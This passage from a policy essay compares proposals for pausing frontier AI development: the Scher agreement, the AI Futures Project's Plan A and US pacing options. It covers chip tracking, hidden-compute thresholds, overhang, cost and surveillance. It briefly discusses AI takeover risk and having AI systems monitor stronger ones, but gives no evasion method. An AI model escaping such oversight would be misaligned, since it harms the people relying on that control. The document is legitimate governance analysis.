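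| *Keep the Future Human* | compute caps enforced by hardware, and stricter liability | training and the speed of inference |
| Superintelligence Strategy | threats to sabotage a rival's project, and measures against chip smuggling and model theft | rivals' projects, and other groups' access to chips and models |

Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control inference as well as training, and Scher and colleagues expect this to require more invasive measures. Waiting for clearer evidence of danger therefore makes the eventual treaty more intrusive.

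Barnett and colleagues think a moratorium on chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without control of existing chips or research. That seems too optimistic today, because if the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips were as fast as H100s, 1 percent of them could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. The moratorium's advantage is that it is ready to use. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to verifying that a factory has shut down, but they think consolidation and inference-only hardware need significant further work.

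### The Scher agreement in stages

The agreement by Scher and colleagues combines more instruments than any other plan here: training limits, chip tracking, consolidation, a research ban, export controls and, as a last resort, force. Each covers a gap left by another. The research ban, for example, keeps the cluster cap useful for longer, because without the ban the cap would have to shrink as algorithms improved.

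Few governments would accept all of this at once, so Scher and colleagues propose introducing it in stages. The United States and China would begin with confidence-building and transparency measures, such as notifying each other of large training runs, and take on heavier obligations as political support grew. They point out that arms control has usually developed this way and governments could take the early steps now.

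They argue against delay on the grounds that more chips will spread, that governments may build secret facilities once they recognise AI's military value, and that nobody can predict when models will become dangerous. These reasons also count against a slow introduction, because notification solves none of these problems. The early stages should therefore include the tasks that become harder with time, above all a register of chips. Barnett and colleagues also want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon.

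### Plan A

A rival plan would resume training much sooner. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The story is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and five of its authors gave the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a summary for businesses. In the story, the deal begins in 2029 and works as follows.

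1. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them, and so do their suppliers. Within a year, governments account for the chips of every company that holds more than about 2,800.
2. All new training stops. Existing models keep running, and each side fits the other's data centres with devices that check for training.
3. In 2030 training resumes. Developers publish almost all their research, so that competitors and outside auditors can spot dangerous methods.
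4. Capability rises under limits until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. Development then pauses again while researchers, helped by these systems, work out how to make stronger ones safe. A careful expansion towards superintelligence begins in 2040.

By the end of the first year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI computing power. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the text, gives 1.5 percent in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Outside analysts currently do far worse. Epoch AI could trace only 78 percent of frontier chips to named owners, so both figures depend on access to private records.

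Hiding one percent of the world's chips would still leave a lot of computing power unmonitored. In the story, 2,800 chips are 0.001 percent of the world's stock, which implies a total of 280 million H100-equivalents. One percent of that is 2.8 million, enough to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days. This is tolerable under the plan partly because monitored computing grows to 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, when the hidden chips would be less than 0.005 percent of the total. Alexander reports the group's estimate that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the original chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

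Scher and colleagues reject this kind of reasoning because they think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. A project with a tiny share of the world's chips may be unable to overtake a rival with thousands of times as many, but it could still build a system that its developers cannot control. People who mainly fear being overtaken can therefore accept rapid growth in monitored chips, while those who mainly fear loss of control have more reason to stop chip production and keep searching for unmonitored chips.

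The plans also differ on research. Scher and colleagues would ban the publication of dangerous methods, whereas Plan A would publish nearly everything and steer progress towards larger data centres and away from better algorithms, on the grounds that governments can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open research might give everyone a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware. Another asked what secrecy would achieve if American and Chinese officials both knew the method, since each government could then use it secretly. Secrecy would still keep the method from other states and private groups, but it would not make the two governments trust each other.

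The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter withdrawal. According to Hamamoto, each country would build new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its own chips to keep them from the other. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that exposed data centres invite seizure, sabotage or hasty destruction after a false alarm, and that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries. The forum critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips might gain by triggering the destruction of both sides' chips. Experts might disagree about whether a rival's AI had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

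### Slowing American developers first

Plan A puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation. In August the group suggested that the reverse order might work better. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the American government:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies must use all their computing to run models for outside customers.
- **Required shares.** Companies must use at least 70 percent of their computing for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, for example.
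- **Older models only.** Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A risk limit.** Independent assessors estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government sets a maximum.

The group would usually begin with the pause, then replace it with either required shares or the older-model rule, and work towards the risk limit. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would enforce the rules.

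Publication makes the safety share easier to enforce. Auditors would not have to decide whether an experiment served safety or capability, because a company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. The customer share has a loophole, since an outside firm could use a company's model to generate training data and sell it back to the company. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' conversations.

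If a treaty requires companies to devote a fixed share of their chips to customers and safety research, the number left for AI development still grows as they acquire more chips. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents and must devote 95 percent of them to those uses. The other 50,000 could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under eight months, and doubling the company's stock of chips would halve that time. Required shares would slow development considerably, especially since leading laboratories may now spend around half their computing on AI research, but the slowdown would not last long without a limit on chips.

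The risk limit is harder to apply because nobody knows how to measure the risk accurately. To illustrate, the group supposes that full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of AI takeover and that regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent. With three leading companies, the limit would be roughly 1 percent per company per month. The group calls this limit enormously high, noting that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

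A domestic slowdown would also be brief unless China joined. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, compared with the six months that Scher and colleagues suggest. Its estimate is longer because Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models and methods.

IFP's less demanding programme, set out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), follows up the think tank's assessment of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. IFP recommends verification work with China, which would shorten the delay between a decision to pause and a pause that each side could check, but would not itself slow any developer.

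The three plans that would slow development differ as follows.

| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A | US pacing options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | stops, then resumes under shared limits | stops or slows |
| New chips | tracked and kept under monitoring | production grows under monitoring | no limit |
| AI research | dangerous work banned | nearly all published | safety work published |
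| Hidden chips | search down to 16 H100s | accept about 1 percent | not covered |
| Likely duration | potentially decades | until about 2040 | about a year, unless China joins |

### Who decides that training may resume

A pause needs a way to end. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions:

- researchers have solved problems in AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend) successfully for years
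- experts agree that the methods would work for superintelligence
- governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of models
- a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to do the work

They leave the exact terms open. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a public statement that sets a similar test, requiring "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. Neither text specifies who would certify that consensus or how much disagreement would prevent it.

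Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a permanent change to a training threshold needs the approval of both the United States and China, so either could prolong the pause. A government that believed the conditions had been met but could not persuade the other would have to wait or give notice of withdrawal. This makes premature resumption less likely but also gives the more confident country a reason to leave.

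Plan A has a vaguer procedure. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider it safe and American ones do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until both countries ban it. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this sort of contest with procedures, and that governments would want to see them before making their economies vulnerable to each other. It doubts that any tie-breaking rule would suit both countries. One of the plan's authors replied that the group would welcome a better design, and that open research would improve on the present situation even without one. The reply reasonably compares the plan with having no deal, but it does not explain why a government would sign.

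The plans also differ on how long a pause should last. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Alexander gives three reasons for finishing sooner: treaties tend to collapse, secret projects keep working, and better technology eventually brings dangerous training within reach of small laboratories. The AI Futures Project says an indefinite halt might be better than Plan A. But Hamamoto reports that the project expects such a halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade, with less safety research done by then than under Plan A.

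That expectation depends on whether expert-level AI systems can help solve alignment. Plan A would keep them in guarded data centres and have other AI systems watch their work. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be neither trustworthy nor controllable, and that systems capable enough to solve alignment are also more dangerous to build. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, gives the plan a 72 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover, compared with 25 percent for a full-speed race. He describes these figures as rough guesses and gives none for an indefinite halt, so they can't be used to choose between a short pause and a long one.

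### Whether progress would jump when the pause ended

Chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause could make development very fast afterwards. The AI Futures Project compares unused computing power to "dry tinder". The table shows how much developers' effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) would grow over a five-year pause. It covers cases where the stock of chips doubles each year or production stops, and where algorithms improve at their recent pace or a tenth of it.

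| | Algorithms improve 3× a year | Algorithms improve 1.12× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips double every year | 7,800× | 56× |
| No new chips | 243× | 1.8× |

Production controls and research controls are therefore complements, because the jump could still be large with only one of them. With both, little would be left to release, although developers might need years to rebuild factories and research teams.

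The figures overstate how much of the change would be sudden if the parties raise their limits gradually, as Plan A proposes. But if the treaty collapses, developers could turn all their chips to training at once, and Plan A would have allowed the stock to grow enormously by then. Plan A therefore calls for the means to destroy chips. Without such means, a treaty that allows rapid chip growth could be more dangerous when it fails than one that prevents such growth.

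A commenter on the announcement proposed a variant that would heavily restrict the chip supply and let algorithms improve as fast as the remaining chips allowed. The commenter guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The variant would leave less computing power to release and require less policing of researchers, but researchers would still accumulate ideas, which can't be confiscated.

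### The economic cost

The direct cost of a pause depends mainly on whether existing models keep running. Companies that stopped training could use the freed chips to serve customers. According to Hamamoto, this roughly doubles the computing available to users in the AI Futures Project's story of an indefinite halt. The main losers would be investors who had paid for data centres expecting stronger models, and everyone who would have benefited from those models.

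A general shutdown would be much more expensive. If the world's frontier AI chips are worth about $600 billion and last five years, leaving 80 percent of them idle would waste about $96 billion a year, or $8 billion a month. Many of the chips are older and cheaper than this estimate implies, but it leaves out buildings, wages and lost services, which could cost far more.

The larger objection is that a pause might delay medical discoveries and make people poorer than they could have been. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that people can enjoy the benefits only if they avoid the risks. Alexander argues that growth under Plan A, though supposedly slow, would still be faster than most AI enthusiasts expect without the plan.

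That argument relies on forecasts that many economists would dispute. In the plan, the American economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032. Hamamoto cites James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, who doubts this is realistic. If AI is less powerful than the group expects, a pause would give up smaller benefits but also prevent less danger. The economic case for a pause is weakest if AI can greatly increase growth without much risk of catastrophe.

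### Abuse of power

The instruments that keep AI services running also create the greatest opportunities for surveillance. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A would give governments physical access to readable traffic from nearly all AI use. The plan promises that some services will keep no record of customers' requests, but the paper reports limits of 100,000 H100-equivalents for services with a full guarantee, 100 million for those with a partial one and 100 billion for those with none. About 99.9 percent of the computing would then have no guarantee. If people used AI for business, politics and private advice, a government that monitored it could learn almost everything about them.

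The author who replied said that the plan would still work with much more private computing and without its ban on releasing advanced open models. He also argued that the alternatives would concentrate power further, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. Another participant answered that the governments running the scheme would have a strong incentive to drop the privacy rules. No plan can rule this out, but its designers can limit what the equipment is able to collect. A power sensor that takes few readings is much safer for users than a cable tap that can read their messages.

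Scher and colleagues reply that many of the necessary powers have precedents, since the US government already conducts surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some nuclear publications. These precedents show that such rules are legally possible, but they do little to reassure someone who thinks governments already abuse their existing powers.

Simple rules leave officials less room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project notes that a required computing share applies equally to every leading company, whereas a hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. Bribery would also be easier to detect under a numerical rule. These advantages favour computing limits in countries with weak courts, even though a good risk assessment would target danger more precisely.

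### What could start in three months, and what needs three years

Suppose that American and Chinese leaders agree in January 2027 to start a pause on 1 April, with no verification equipment ready. They could begin with five measures:

- Both governments forbid new training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Owners declare every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the two countries compare the declarations with satellite images and sales records.
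- About 1,000 inspectors go to the hundred largest sites.
- Factories store new AI chips under guard until a registry is ready.
- Owners switch off most of their chips, and inspectors seal and meter the power supplies.

The last measure would replace the missing equipment. The AI Futures Project expects that, without preparation, each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time. Even that would give incomplete assurance, because the 96 sites in Epoch AI's survey hold only about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. For most of the rest, each government would have to rely on the other's police and records.

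An American slowdown could start with less disruption. The group thinks the government could require one today with little setup, though some options may need Congress. The group also thinks auditors inside the companies could check that the companies used their chips to serve customers. China would probably not accept American auditors' findings.

By early 2030, a second package could let most chips run again. Alexander expects suitable monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. Installation would take longer, and new buildings for consolidated chips would need at least 18 months. Devices that restrict existing data centres to inference would help most, because users could keep their services while training remained halted. *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* says parts of this technology are under development but need more work. With a complete registry and several years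 of sales records, the parties might also lower the training limit to 10²⁵ FLOP. Locks that a government laboratory could not break would probably still be years away.

The difficult period would be the nearly three years between the packages, when companies and the public would press for their chips back and the governments might accept weak checks to end the shutdown. The governments could shorten this period by paying for the monitoring equipment before they agreed to pause. Each month saved would avoid about $8 billion in costs from idle hardware alone.
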